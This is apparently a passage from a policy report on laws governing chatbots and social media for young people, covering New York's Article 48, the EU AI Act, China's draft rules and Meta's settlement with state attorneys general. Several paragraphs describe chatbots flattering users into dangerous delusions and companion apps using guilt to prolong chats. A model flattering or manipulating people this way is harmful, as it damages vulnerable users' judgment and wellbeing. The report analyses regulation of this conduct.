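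New York's second law, Article 48, goes furthest in regulating what a chatbot can write. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The banned features include flattery, personal opinions, claims to human emotions and encouragement of secrecy. Unlike Article 47, the law covers general assistants as well as companions. Companies must check users' ages and cannot rely only on a user's claim to be an adult. They must also offer a method that either requires no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

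Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. If a 15-year-old asks for feedback on an essay and the chatbot replies, "I think your opening is excellent", it may have both offered an opinion and flattered the user. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement by the Business Council, a New York business lobby, argues that the law would in effect bar minors from increasingly essential tools. A company could avoid barring them by training a plainer chatbot for teenagers, but it would be awkward to learn from a tutor that had to avoid every sentence resembling praise.

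One of the prohibitions could make crisis replies worse. New York's law bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. Read literally, this would stop a safety summary from connecting a warning sign on Monday with another on Thursday. California's definition of memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's list does not. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which might clarify the point.

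Laws of this kind are likely to raise free-speech objections in court. Bans on opinions and flattery depend on what the chatbot writes, unlike limits on time or notifications. The judge in the Garcia case did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The closest precedent is a challenge by the trade group NetChoice to an earlier California law on personalised feeds for minors. In September 2025, a federal appeals court blocked that law's rule on hiding like counts but let most of the law stand while the challenge continued. President Trump has also warned states against regulating AI, though Congress has done little to replace their laws.

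The newest rules also leave adults with less protection. The Belgian man, Stein-Erik Soelberg and many of those with delusional spirals were adults, and several were isolated or already ill. For people like them, the state laws provide mainly crisis protocols and notices that the chatbot is not human. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery. One argument for treating adults differently is that they have a stronger claim to decide how to spend their time and whom or what to talk to. Limits that users choose themselves respect that claim, but neither state requires companies to offer them to adults.

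### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects people of all ages. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit, in similarly harmful ways, vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

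These conditions make the ban narrow. A companion app that uses guilt to keep someone chatting for another minute may be manipulative, but the lost minute is not significant harm. When a chatbot's flattery feeds a dangerous delusion, it may cause serious harm, but if the flattery is an accidental result of training, the company could argue that it was not purposefully manipulative. A regulator would also have to show that the technique led the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the difficulty of proving causation also makes the individual cases hard to judge.

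The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act, citing its endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

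Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require companies offering human-like AI to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also bar companies from designing products to replace social contact or create dependence. A person could provide the practical help that models often leave out, but companies would need trained staff at all hours and would gain wide access to private conversations.

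### Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general

Lawsuits can also change how products work without new legislation. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled claims over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) put the maximum cost at $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

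The settlement requires Meta to limit how long teenagers can use its apps each day and to restrict access and notifications late at night. Meta must also prompt teenagers to pause, hide like counts by default, give parents more controls and let teenagers switch to a chronological feed. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified level of accuracy.

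The time limits will probably matter more than the chronological feed, because it may be that few teenagers will choose that feed, and it reduced time on Instagram by only 10% in the 2020 experiment. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the settlement does not address endless scroll, one of the features the Los Angeles jury considered.

About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and financial obligations. If they do, Meta will also have to extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. This addresses a real problem, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but it also makes Meta's strictest limits depend on whether its competitors accept similar terms.

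An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, expects the reports to remain confidential. If they do, the states could learn whether the limits reduce late-night use or just move it to another app, but parents and outside researchers could not.
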